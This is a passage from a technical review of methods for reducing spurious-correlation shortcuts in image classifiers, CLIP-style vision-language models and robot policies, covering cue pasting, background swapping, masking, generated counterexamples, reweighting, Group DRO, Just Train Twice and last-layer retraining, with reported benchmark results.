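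The solution is to paste the cue into images of both classes. The editor pastes a new copy over the old one in eight ninths of the A images that have the cue. Each class then consists of 80% images with a pasted cue, 10% with a natural cue and 10% with no cue, so the cue, the marks and any combination of the two are equally common in both classes. The new copy has to hide the old one, because otherwise many A images, but no B images, would show the cue twice.

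| Edit | Cue in A / B | Paste marks in A / B | Best accuracy from cue and marks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 90% |
| Unrelated objects on half of all images | 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 90% |
| Cue on half of all images | 95% / 55% | 50% / 50% | 70% |
| Cue on eight ninths of the B images without it | 90% / 90% | 0% / 80% | 90% |
| The same, and cue over eight ninths of the A images with it | 90% / 90% | 80% / 80% | 50% |

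The 70% figure depends on a pasted cue always hiding any natural cue underneath. If the natural cue stayed visible and the model could tell it from a pasted one, the figure would go back up to 90%.

### When edited images look different from real ones

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that this problem arises more generally when synthetic images are added to a real dataset. If one value of the cue is more common in one class and another value is more common in another class, no choice of synthetic images can make the label independent of the cue and the image's source (real or synthetic) taken together. The real images keep their original correlation, so a model that can recognise a real image can keep using the shortcut on it. In Waterbirds, for example, adding synthetic landbirds on water would let a model learn that water means a waterbird in a real image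 and a landbird in a synthetic one.

Pasting in both classes avoids this because the edited images replace real ones. Only 20% of each class remains unedited, and the cue is balanced in that 20%. However, the replacement removes most of the natural examples of the cue in class A.

Qraitem and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to the training data of ResNet-50 image classifiers. One of their datasets, SpuCo Animals, contains pictures of big and small dogs indoors and outdoors, and of landbirds and waterbirds on land and water. The table gives accuracy on the group of real test images that the classifiers got wrong most often, averaged over several strengths of the correlation.

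| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% |
| Balanced synthetic images only | 51.2% |
| Real images plus a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% |
| Real images plus synthetic ones that fill up the small groups | 59.5% |
| Balanced synthetic images first, then real images | 72.6% |

The best result came from training on only synthetic images in one stage and only real images in the next, so the difference between them could not help the model in either stage.

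Balance explains only part of the gain, though. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, the task was to detect a smile, and gender was the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images and 82.3% when the model trained on balanced synthetic images before the real ones. When the synthetic images had the same bias as the real ones, it was 69.6%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came without balancing, perhaps because more pictures of faces help in any case. The real images used in the second stage are also biased, and Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the model may relearn the shortcut from them.

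### Pasting the cue itself

The simplest edit is to paste the cue at random into images of every class. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, did this for photographs of skin lesions, some of which have a black frame around the lesion. In the images they labelled by hand, frames appeared in 26% of the malignant lesions and 5% of the benign ones. They trained three image classifiers, pasting frames onto the training images with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. To measure directly how much the classifiers relied on frames, they then added a frame to every test image and counted how many predictions flipped.

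When no frames were pasted onto the training images, adding a frame to an image flipped 66.6% of a vision transformer's predictions, nearly always from benign to malignant. Pasting frames onto half of the training images reduced this share to 2.1%. For DenseNet121, the share fell from 25.6% to 0.7%.

Random pasting works better on this dataset than it would in the example with 90% and 10%, because frames were rare in both classes. By the same arithmetic, pasting a frame onto half of all images lowers the odds that a frame gives in favour of malignancy from five to one to about 1.2 to one. The absence of a frame still favours "benign", but only by 1.3 to one, so a model could never gain much from using it.

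The increase in errors depended on the model and the pasted artifact, although the paper's summary describes it as negligible. With frames, it was negligible for DenseNet121 and the vision transformer, but EfficientNet-B2's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 86.6% to 83.2% with frames on a quarter of the images, and to 73.0% with frames on all of them. When the vision transformer trained with pasted ruler marks, its F1 score fell from 88.9% to about 80% at every pasting probability. Rulers also flipped more predictions after training with a pasting probability of 0.75 than after training without pasting (3.9% against 2.5%).

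Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues also pasted the frames into their test images. They used different frames for training and testing, so memorisation of particular frames can't explain the results, but the models may still have learned to ignore pasted frames while continuing to use natural ones. Comparing photographs with natural frames to the same photographs with the frames cropped out would help to settle this.

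### Text as a pasted cue

Researchers studying contrastive VLMs have pasted text onto images more often than any other cue. A sticky note with "iPod" written on it can make CLIP misidentify the object behind it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the misleading text in SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs, lowered the accuracy of 99 VLMs by an average of 26%.

PAINT, a method from 2022, fine-tunes CLIP on ordinary images with synthetic text pasted onto them, then averages the new weights with the old ones, as *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the final model uses

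$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ keeps more of what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a smaller one keeps more of its earlier abilities. One of those abilities is reading, which a user needs when the question is about a sign.

The choice of words to paste matters for the same reason as the choice of images to paste onto. If the pasted word always names a wrong class, a model in a two-class task can find the correct class by choosing the one the word doesn't name. With 100 classes this matters much less, because the word rules out only one of them. Drawing the word at random from all the class names, including the correct one, avoids the problem.

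Much of the newer work on text in images does not edit the training images. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds the components of CLIP's image encoder that respond to text and suppresses them when the model is in use, with no fine-tuning. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also intervenes at test time. An earlier method, Defense-Prefix, learns an extra token to put before the class name in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Less is More* (2023) recommends filtering out images that contain text before training CLIP, which avoids paste marks but loses whatever else the model could have learned from those images.

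The test sets for these defences have become more realistic. A well-known set contains 171 photographs of everyday objects with sticky notes. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* adds a set made by inserting text into 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an image-editing model. A defence trained on flat, computer-drawn lettering may fail on text that matches the scene's lighting and surfaces, so such a test is useful for any method that pastes text onto training images.

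### What unrelated objects teach a contrastive model

Pasting objects into other pictures began as a way to get more training data for models that find and outline objects. Early work chose places that suited the object, and later work found that pasting at random also gave substantial gains. *Enrich the content of the image Using Context-Aware Copy Paste* (2024) criticises random pasting because it ignores which objects normally occur together. Ignoring this is useful for breaking a spurious correlation, because a boat that appears in kitchens as often as on lakes no longer predicts water. But this only works if the pasted object is the cue or the labelled object, so pasting teapots into the images would not weaken the link between boats and water.

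In contrastive training there is also a caption to consider. Suppose an editor pastes a traffic cone into a photograph with the caption "a gull on a lake". Leaving aside constants and the fixed length of the embedding, the part of CLIP's loss that compares an image with all the captions moves the image embedding $u_i$ in the direction

$$v_i - \sum_{j} p_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model assigns to caption $j$ for image $i$. If other captions in the batch mention traffic cones, the pasted cone raises their probabilities, and the update moves the image away from them. Over many such images, the encoder learns to give the cone less weight. If no caption in the batch mentions a cone or anything like one, the update has little to do with cones, and the paste teaches the encoder very little. In both cases the lake is still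 in the picture and still in the caption, so the model has the same reason as before to link gulls with lakes.

An encoder that learns to ignore whatever the caption omits, such as a traffic cone added to the picture, may be worse at answering later questions about cones. Adding the object to the caption ("a gull on a lake with a traffic cone") rewards the encoder for recognizing it instead. Captions can also name the spurious cue. If an editor moves the gull to a forest and the caption says so, the encoder has to match "gull" to the bird and "forest" to the trees. *SAGE* suggested that CLIP learns to associate birds with scenery because captions leave the scenery out, and naming the scenery would address that cause directly.

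Few studies have tested pasting as a way of training VLMs. One of the closest, *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023), instead erased objects from photographs and used the edited images to search for captions. CLIP still retrieved captions that named the erased object, such as "food" for a picture with the food removed. After fine-tuning on a dataset that included such edited images, the model retrieved captions that named only what was visible. These are selected examples, so they show the kind of error that fine-tuning can correct but not how often it does.

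*Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) fine-tuned CLIP with distractor images, but these are separate pictures that the model must learn not to match with a caption. The paper trained only CLIP's text encoder, so it could not change which cues the image embeddings contain. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studies generative models and includes fine-tuning on synthetic images.

Other studies add objects only to test a model. In *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced* (2024), distractors lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by up to 5.7 points from a baseline of 43.7%. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) inserted one to four objects into each of 4,050 ImageNet photographs and asked four generative VLMs to reason about the main object. Objects associated with a different class, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle,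 lowered accuracy most, while objects associated with the right class did little or no harm. Reliance on spurious cues explains this pattern better than a general difficulty with clutter, which would have lowered accuracy with both kinds of object.

VLMs can detect the marks left by pasting, so they can presumably also learn to use them when making predictions. When Bae and colleagues overlaid objects directly onto images while building their dataset, a model's written reasoning included "the image might be a composite or edited photo". They used a generative editor instead, and people checked the results.

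MixGen is a method for enlarging a set of image-caption pairs, and it shows how an edit can go wrong when it changes the caption too. As *MixGen* (2022) defines it, it blends two images pixel by pixel and joins their captions:

$$I_k = \lambda I_i + (1-\lambda) I_j, \qquad T_k = \text{concat}(T_i, T_j).$$

MixGen's blended pairs replace some of the ordinary pairs in each batch. A later *Neurocomputing* paper, which introduced a variant called RobustMixGen, reported that MixGen can itself create spurious correlations.

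Under the formula, every blended image looks like a double exposure and has a double caption, so this could happen if the model matches such images with long captions without recognising anything in either. If half the pairs in a batch are blends, this cue lowers the contrastive loss by up to $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, as much as a land or water background does. A blend also puts one picture's objects on top of another's scenery, and the result counts as a correct match for both captions. Because the pairing is random, no particular object should become tied to a particular scene in a large dataset, but in a small one some accidental combinations will repeat.

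### Swapping backgrounds

When the spurious cue is the background, an editor can cut out the object and paste it onto a different background. Placing every bird in the Waterbirds training set on both land and water would give 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds on each background. Half of each class would then be on water, so the background would give no clue to the class, although there would still be more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Every image would also be a composite, so marks left by pasting would occur equally in both classes.

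Swapping needs an accurate outline of each object. If the outline is slightly too large, a rim of the old background is copied with the bird, and a thin blue edge around most waterbirds could preserve the shortcut. New backgrounds can also contain objects. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some Waterbirds backgrounds already had birds in them, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. Some species also had the wrong label. After they removed those images and corrected the labels, standard training reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported. Much of the apparent reliance on the background may therefore have come from faults in the dataset, although the two teams' training may have differed in other ways.

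Swapping backgrounds is also a good way to test how much a model relies on them. The Background Challenge, built from nine broad ImageNet classes, puts each object on a background from another image of the same class or on a random one. Both versions are composites, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from what the background shows. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 89.8% with same-class backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones, a gap of 14.2 points.

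*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses pictures of backgrounds for another purpose, unlearning, which tries to erase associations that a model already has.

### Masking what the model uses

Pasting and swapping both require someone to know the cue in advance. MaskTune was an early attempt to do without that knowledge. It first trains an image classifier in the standard way. A heatmap method then estimates how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer, and MaskTune blacks out the pixels whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above the image's average:

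$$\hat{x} = \mathbf{1}[A(x) \le \mu + 2\sigma] \odot x.$$

Here $A(x)$ is the heatmap, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Finally, the classifier trains on the masked images for one pass at a low learning rate, which forces it to find other evidence for the same label. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that longer training made the classifier forget what it had learned.

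On CelebA, worst-group accuracy for blond hair rose from 47.2% to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On a corrected version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.8% to 86.4%. A method that used group labels throughout training reached 89.3%.

MaskTune does not distinguish spurious cues from core features. If the classifier already looks at the bird, the mask covers the bird and pushes the classifier to rely on the water. Results on the Background Challenge suggest that the method mostly adds to the features the classifier uses rather than replacing them. Accuracy rose to 91.1% with same-class backgrounds and 78.6% with random ones, so the gap shrank only from 14.2 points to 12.5. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues say that the new model uses both the object and the background.

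The position of the masks may also predict the label. If the classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, for example, the black patches in waterbird images will tend to lie on the background. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point out that masking does not remove a cue that affects every pixel slightly, such as a camera's colour tint.

### Generating counterexamples

Generative models can produce images a dataset lacks. *ASPIRE* (2023) looks for objects and backgrounds that may be spurious, makes images without them, and trains an image generator on those images to depict each class. The generator then produces many more images for retraining. This is more flexible than cutting and pasting, but it depends on the generator's ability to depict a class without its usual surroundings. It also adds synthetic images to a biased real dataset, which is the situation the theorem in *From Fake to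 Real* describes.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses the classifier's own mistakes to decide which images to make. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give the procedure as follows:

1. Take a training image and choose a label other than its true one.
2. Use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to change the image just enough for the classifier to give the chosen label.
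3. Ask a teacher whether the core feature has changed.
4. If it has not, add the new image to the training set with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a classifier uses a copyright tag to predict whether a face is smiling. The smallest edit that changes its prediction from "smiling" to "serious" may alter the tag and leave the smile alone. The teacher still labels the edited image "smiling", and it goes back into the training set with that label. This way, the altered tag is paired with the correct label without anyone having to identify the tag in advance.

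They tested this on five image datasets, with 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96 between cue and label in the first four. The follicle dataset kept its natural correlation between a follicle's size and its type. The table gives average group accuracy, which is the mean accuracy over the four groups. A rule that uses only the cue scores 50% on this measure.

| Method | Square brightness | Smile, with copyright tag | Blond hair, with gender | Cancer cells, with hospital | Follicle type, with size |
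|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Random edits by a diffusion model | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Refitting the last layer on balanced groups | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Penalising sensitivity to the known cue | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Random edits made little difference on most of the datasets, so the gains did not come from more varied images alone. The teacher's decisions were also essential, since the classifier's accuracy fell to chance when a teacher accepted or rejected images at random.

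These methods are harder to compare than they appear in the table. Bender and colleagues say that the other methods had an advantage because they received perfect group labels. But the teacher in most of the experiments was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation, and anyone who had such a network could use it instead of the biased one. They also tried a human teacher, the realistic case, but only on the artificial squares with a correlation of 0.6, where it improved the classifier.

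The method depends on the image generator as much as on the teacher. With three other ways of making counterfactual images, accuracy on the cancer dataset stayed at 55.3% or fell below it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation raised the accuracy of a small network trained from scratch by 23.4 points on that dataset. It raised the accuracy of UNI, a large pretrained model for tissue images, by 2.7 points with full fine-tuning and by 4.6 when only a linear classifier on top was trained. Bender and colleagues have tested the method only on image classifiers, but VLMs are also large pretrained models, so their gains would probably be closer to UNI's than to the small network's.

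The objection about synthetic data also applies to the generated images. Every smiling face with the wrong tag is generated, while most smiling faces with the usual tag are real. A classifier that detected the generator's traces could keep its old rule for real images and reverse it for generated ones. But if that had happened, the classifier would still have failed on real test images from the rare groups, and average group accuracy could not have risen to 94.5% on the squares.

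### Scrubbing visual cues in robot training

Some cues, such as the camera angle of a robot's training videos, are hard to edit out. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) leaves the images as they are and alters the features the model extracts from them. The paper covers vision-language-action models, which build on a VLM and turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into a robot's movements.

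Each experiment had two tasks, each paired with its own visual cue in training. In one simulation, for example, the background was always brown when the robot placed a block on the left and white when it placed one on the right. The test swapped the cues. The shortcut rate is the share of these swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue instead of the instruction.

Task scrubbing adds a small classifier and trains it to identify the task from the visual features alone. The visual part of the model receives the classifier's reversed gradient, so it learns features that make the classifier fail. The instruction then becomes a more dependable guide to the task than the visual features.

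| Setting and model | Success on crossed trials | Shortcut rate | Success on ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, camera angle: SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| Simulation, camera angle: π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| Simulation, camera angle: π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| Simulation, background: π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| Simulation, background: π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
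| Real robot, cup colour and towel: SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |
| Real robot, cup colour and towel: SmolVLA-V1 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

A low success rate alone does not show that a robot uses a shortcut. SmolVLA failed 90% of the crossed trials before scrubbing, yet it never followed the camera angle. The average for π0.5 with the camera angle obscures differences between training runs. Scrubbing worked in two of the three runs, but the shortcut rate stayed at about 90% in the other.

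The results on the real robot are striking but rest on one training run per condition and 20 trials for each combination of task and cue. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the scrubbing strength partly by its success on crossed trials, which would be impossible with only the biased training data. They say there is still no way to choose it from such data alone.

After training, a simple classifier could still identify the task from the visual features. Scrubbing made these features an unreliable guide by keeping them changing during training, but it did not erase the task information. The robot can therefore still see the towel, as a good correction requires, but the model also keeps the information that the shortcut would use.

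The method depends on the instruction to specify the task, so the model can ignore visual evidence of the task without losing information. A bird classifier has only the image to work from. Both the bird's shape and the water predict the label, so removing everything that predicts it would remove the bird along with the background.

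## Reweighting the data and refitting the classifier

Reweighting changes how much each image counts in training without altering the images themselves. It needs no cut-outs or image generator, and it adds no editing marks that a model could exploit. But it also adds no new images, so on Waterbirds the model still has to learn about waterbirds on land from the same 56 images. A variant that takes less compute keeps the trained encoder and refits only the final layer on balanced data.

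### Subsampling and inverse-size weights

The simplest way to balance the groups is subsampling, which keeps every image in the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others. On Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. A rule based only on the background classifies half of these correctly, which is no better than guessing.

The groups don't have to be equal, though. Keeping 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on each background, 480 images in all, also stops the background from predicting the label. But landbirds then outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, which can bias the model toward "landbird" when it is uncertain.

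Weighting keeps all the images and multiplies each one's loss by a number that is larger for smaller groups. With $n$ images in $G$ groups, and $n_g$ images in group $g$, the weight of an image in that group is

$$w_g = \frac{n}{G\,n_g}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g(i)}\,\ell_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\Big(\text{average loss in group } g\Big).$$

Each group now makes up a quarter of the loss, whatever its size.

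| Group | Images, $n_g$ | Weight of each image | $1/n_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.00029 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.52 | 0.00543 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.41 | 0.01786 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 0.00095 |

One waterbird on land counts 3,498/56 ≈ 62 times as much as one landbird on land. This makes training noisier, because a few images now have a large effect on the average. If the losses of single images vary independently and equally, the weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over

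$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g} = \frac{16}{0.02453} \approx 652$$

images. In this sense, 4,795 images have shrunk to about 650.

The waterbirds on land contribute 73% of the sum in the denominator, so they largely determine the result. Adding 56 more would raise the effective sample size to about 1,026, whereas adding 3,498 more landbirds on land would raise it only to 656. Money for more photographs is therefore best spent on the smallest group. The effective sample size measures noise in the average loss, though, not how much a network can learn. A network can still learn what feathers and beaks look like from the landbird photographs with tiny weights.

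Weights can also lose nearly all their effect once a network fits every training image, because the gradients of the individual losses are then close to zero. Training follows the weighted sum of these gradients, so multiplying one of them by 62 changes very little. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports this as a reason to doubt weighting in large networks and cites evidence that subsampling tends to do better. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds reached this point, classifying all its training images correctly. A network can also fit a balanced subsample of 224 images perfectly, but the background in those images does not help it predict the label.

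### Group DRO

Equal weights treat all groups alike, even if the model finds some of them much harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, is the method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

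Training only on the worst group at each step would make the model lurch from one group to another. The practical algorithm therefore gives each group a weight $q_g$ that changes gradually:

1. Start with equal weights, $q_g = 1/G$.
2. Take a batch of images and compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group.
3. Multiply each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
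4. Update the model to reduce $\sum_g q_g L_g$, and return to step 2.

Suppose waterbirds on land have a loss of 1.0 and every other group has a loss of 0.1. If $\eta = 0.01$ and the losses stay the same, waterbirds on land have about 2.5 times the weight of any other group after 100 steps and about 15 times after 300. As their loss falls, the other groups' weights catch up.

This method also fails if the network memorises its training images, because the worst group's training loss is then close to zero. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the two remedies that Sagawa and colleagues used. One is to stop training early or penalise large network weights heavily, which makes memorising harder. The other is to add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of group $g$ when choosing which groups to favour, because small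 groups usually do worse on new images than on training images. With $C=1$, this adds 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption. Someone has to know the spurious cue and record whether it is present in each image.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice, or JTT, replaces the group labels with the mistakes of a first model. If that model has learned the background and little else, its mistakes will mostly be birds on the wrong background. The method has three steps:

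1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies into an error set $E$.
3. Train a second model with each image in $E$ counting $\lambda$ times:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i + \lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i .$$

How well this works depends on what else is in the error set. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the first model's answer departs from the cue. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, show that minority images, in which cue and label disagree, then make up

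$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

of the errors. For Waterbirds, with $\rho=0.95$, they take $\varepsilon=0.02$ as an example and get 72%. The first model would misclassify about 235 of the 240 birds on the wrong background, along with 91 of the 4,555 on the usual one. Counting every error 31 times would then give the two kinds of image equal total weight, and the background would stop being a useful guide.

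The result is very sensitive to $\varepsilon$. If the first model departs from the cue 5% of the time, only half of its errors are minority images, and no finite $\lambda$ can balance the minority and majority images. In general, balance is possible only if $\varepsilon < 1-\rho$, so the first model has to follow the cue more closely than the labels do. This is easier when the cue is very simple. It also requires stopping the first model's training early, before it learns much about birds or starts memorising exceptions.

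Garg and colleagues similarly use mistakes to build a branching classifier that sends misclassified images to "hard" branches. These branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and, in CelebA, 73% of the blond men. In skin-lesion pictures where coloured patches were the spurious cue, they received only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. Mistakes are evidently a useful but incomplete sign that an image belongs to a minority group.

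An image with the wrong label is also likely to end up in the error set. *MaskTune* found mislabelled species in Waterbirds, and JTT would upweight those images when training the second model. JTT also still relies on some group labels, because its users normally choose $\lambda$ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

### Refitting the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting or DFR, does not try to change what the encoder has learned. It divides the network into an encoder $\phi$, which turns an image into a vector, and a final linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$. After standard training, it freezes $\phi$ and fits $W$ and $b$ again on a set $B$ with equal numbers from every group:

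$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ell\big(W\phi(x)+b,\;y\big).$$

Refitting the classifier can work only if the encoder's vectors contain the core feature as well as the cue. Standard training may have given the water too much weight in the final decision, and refitting can shift that weight to the bird.

$B$ should preferably contain only images the encoder did not train on. A network that has memorised its 56 waterbirds on land already classifies them correctly, so refitting the final layer on them would correct almost nothing. Delzer and Bender report that Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed the method, used a set a quarter the size of the training data. The size of $B$ matters because a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image. With only 224 images, many different final layers would fit perfectly, and some would still rely on the water in the background.

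Garg and colleagues collect worst-group accuracies for image classifiers from earlier papers. Group DRO reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, JTT reached 86.7% and 81.1%, and last-layer retraining reached 92.1% and 86.9%. Refitting only the last layer therefore roughly matches retraining the whole network with Group DRO. Last-layer retraining has an advantage over JTT in this comparison, because both methods use group labels on the validation set but only last-layer retraining trains on those images.

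### What these methods do for CLIP

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested the same methods on two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a vision transformer (ViT). It also proposed its own method, contrastive feature recalibration. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Method | Training uses group labels | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT | CelebA, ViT | Chest X-rays, ViT |
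|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | No | 45.6 / 94.1 | 57.9 / 97.6 | 23.3 / 94.3 | 14.1 / 90.5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 75.1 / 83.8 | 90.8 / 96.4 | 88.3 / 91.2 | 67.0 / 73.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 73.2 / 83.8 | 89.7 / 97.8 | 85.6 / 90.8 | 68.1 / 76.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 61.7 / 90.6 | 83.6 / 97.3 | 75.6 / 93.3 | 51.0 / 74.0 |
| Contrastive feature recalibration | No | 76.9 / 77.6 | 88.2 / 96.8 | 84.8 / 87.8 | 64.1 / 73.5 |

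Last-layer retraining raised the ViT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 32 points without lowering average accuracy. On CelebA, the gain was 62 points. The final layer evidently had access to the information needed to recognise a waterbird on land, but standard fine-tuning had made poor use of it.

On chest X-rays, however, every method that raised worst-group accuracy above 50% lowered average accuracy by at least 13 points. Such a drop may mean that the model no longer uses a shortcut that worked for most patients, or that the balanced model is simply worse at reading X-rays from the large groups. The two accuracies alone are not enough to tell which.

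The ResNet-50 also lost more accuracy than the ViT on Waterbirds. You and colleagues suggest that a ViT is less prone to picking up spurious features. But after standard fine-tuning, the ViT had lower worst-group accuracy than the ResNet-50 on CelebA (23.3% against 52.8%) and on chest X-rays (14.1% against 18.5%). More likely, the ViT learned shortcuts just as readily but had better core features for the corrected classifier to use.

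In zero-shot classification, a contrastive VLM's text encoder produces the classifier's weights. Refitting replaces them with weights learned from pictures of two kinds of bird. If the new classifier is a separate layer on top of the image embeddings, the embeddings stay the same, and the user can still compare them with "a photo of a lake". If refitting changes the projection that produces the embeddings, it can affect every other zero-shot classification too.

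### Recalibration without group labels

Contrastive feature recalibration, by You and colleagues, belongs to the second kind because it trains CLIP's final projection and freezes everything before it. It begins much like JTT, by training the projection in the standard way and collecting the training images that the model still misclassifies. Each of these images becomes an anchor, which the method pulls towards correctly classified images of the same class and pushes away from images of other classes.

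Let $v$ be the frozen features of an anchor and $f_\theta(v)$ its embedding after the projection. The positive set $P$ holds a random selection of correctly classified images from the same class, and $c_y$ is a running average of such embeddings, which stands for the centre of the class. The negative set $N$ holds images from other classes. The loss for one anchor is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = -\frac{1}{|P|+1}\sum_{p\,\in\,P\cup\{c_y\}}\log\frac{e^{z_p}}{e^{z_p}+\sum_{m\in N}e^{z_m}},$$

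where $z_p$ and $z_m$ are the similarities between the anchor and each positive or negative example, divided by a temperature.

When a misclassified waterbird is on land, most of the correctly classified waterbirds will be on water. The projection can bring the misclassified bird and the correctly classified ones together only by giving less weight to the directions in which land and water differ. This is presumably why the method helps, and it suggests that the method will help less if the error set contains many birds on their usual background.

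A second loss covers the whole training set and pulls images of the same class together while pushing different classes apart. It keeps the projection from overfitting the small error set. Without this loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 76.9% to 69.7% with the ResNet-50, but only from 88.2% to 87.1% with the ViT. Removing the class centre from the positive examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points with the ResNet-50 and 2.6 with the ViT. Choosing the most similar images as negatives did slightly worse than choosing them at random, although similar negatives should make the task harder and more instructive.

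With the ViT, recalibration comes within about four points of last-layer retraining on all three datasets in the table, even though it trains without group labels. The ResNet-50 result on Waterbirds is less impressive than its worst-group accuracy suggests. The model is almost equally accurate on every group, with 76.9% on the worst group and 77.6% on average, but this is partly because its average accuracy fell by more than 16 points. With JTT, average accuracy stayed at 90.6%.

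You et al. also plot worst-group accuracy on a validation set during training, and computing it requires group labels. A user without any would need another way to decide when to stop training.

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also refits the final layer without group labels, but it alters the training embeddings themselves. The method first selects the validation images with the highest loss in each class. It then repeatedly fits the final layer to the embeddings of some training images, measures the loss on the hard validation images, and adjusts the training embeddings to reduce that loss. The altered embeddings no longer correspond exactly to any photograph. Because the encoder stays frozen, the procedure takes only a few minutes on one graphics processor, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that it also works with CLIP's encoder. Like JTT, HSFM treats high loss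 as a sign that a shortcut has failed, so wrong labels could mislead it too.

### Balancing CLIP's pretraining data

These methods correct a model after pretraining. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried balancing the pretraining data instead. They trained more than 150 contrastive models, most on a billion image-text pairs each, and studied perceived gender and its links with occupations.

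Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $s_k$ be 1 if a pair shows or mentions attribute $k$, such as a woman, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of pairs that should have this attribute. Let $y_r$ be 1 if the pair shows or mentions occupation $r$, such as a pilot. M4 looks for weights that satisfy

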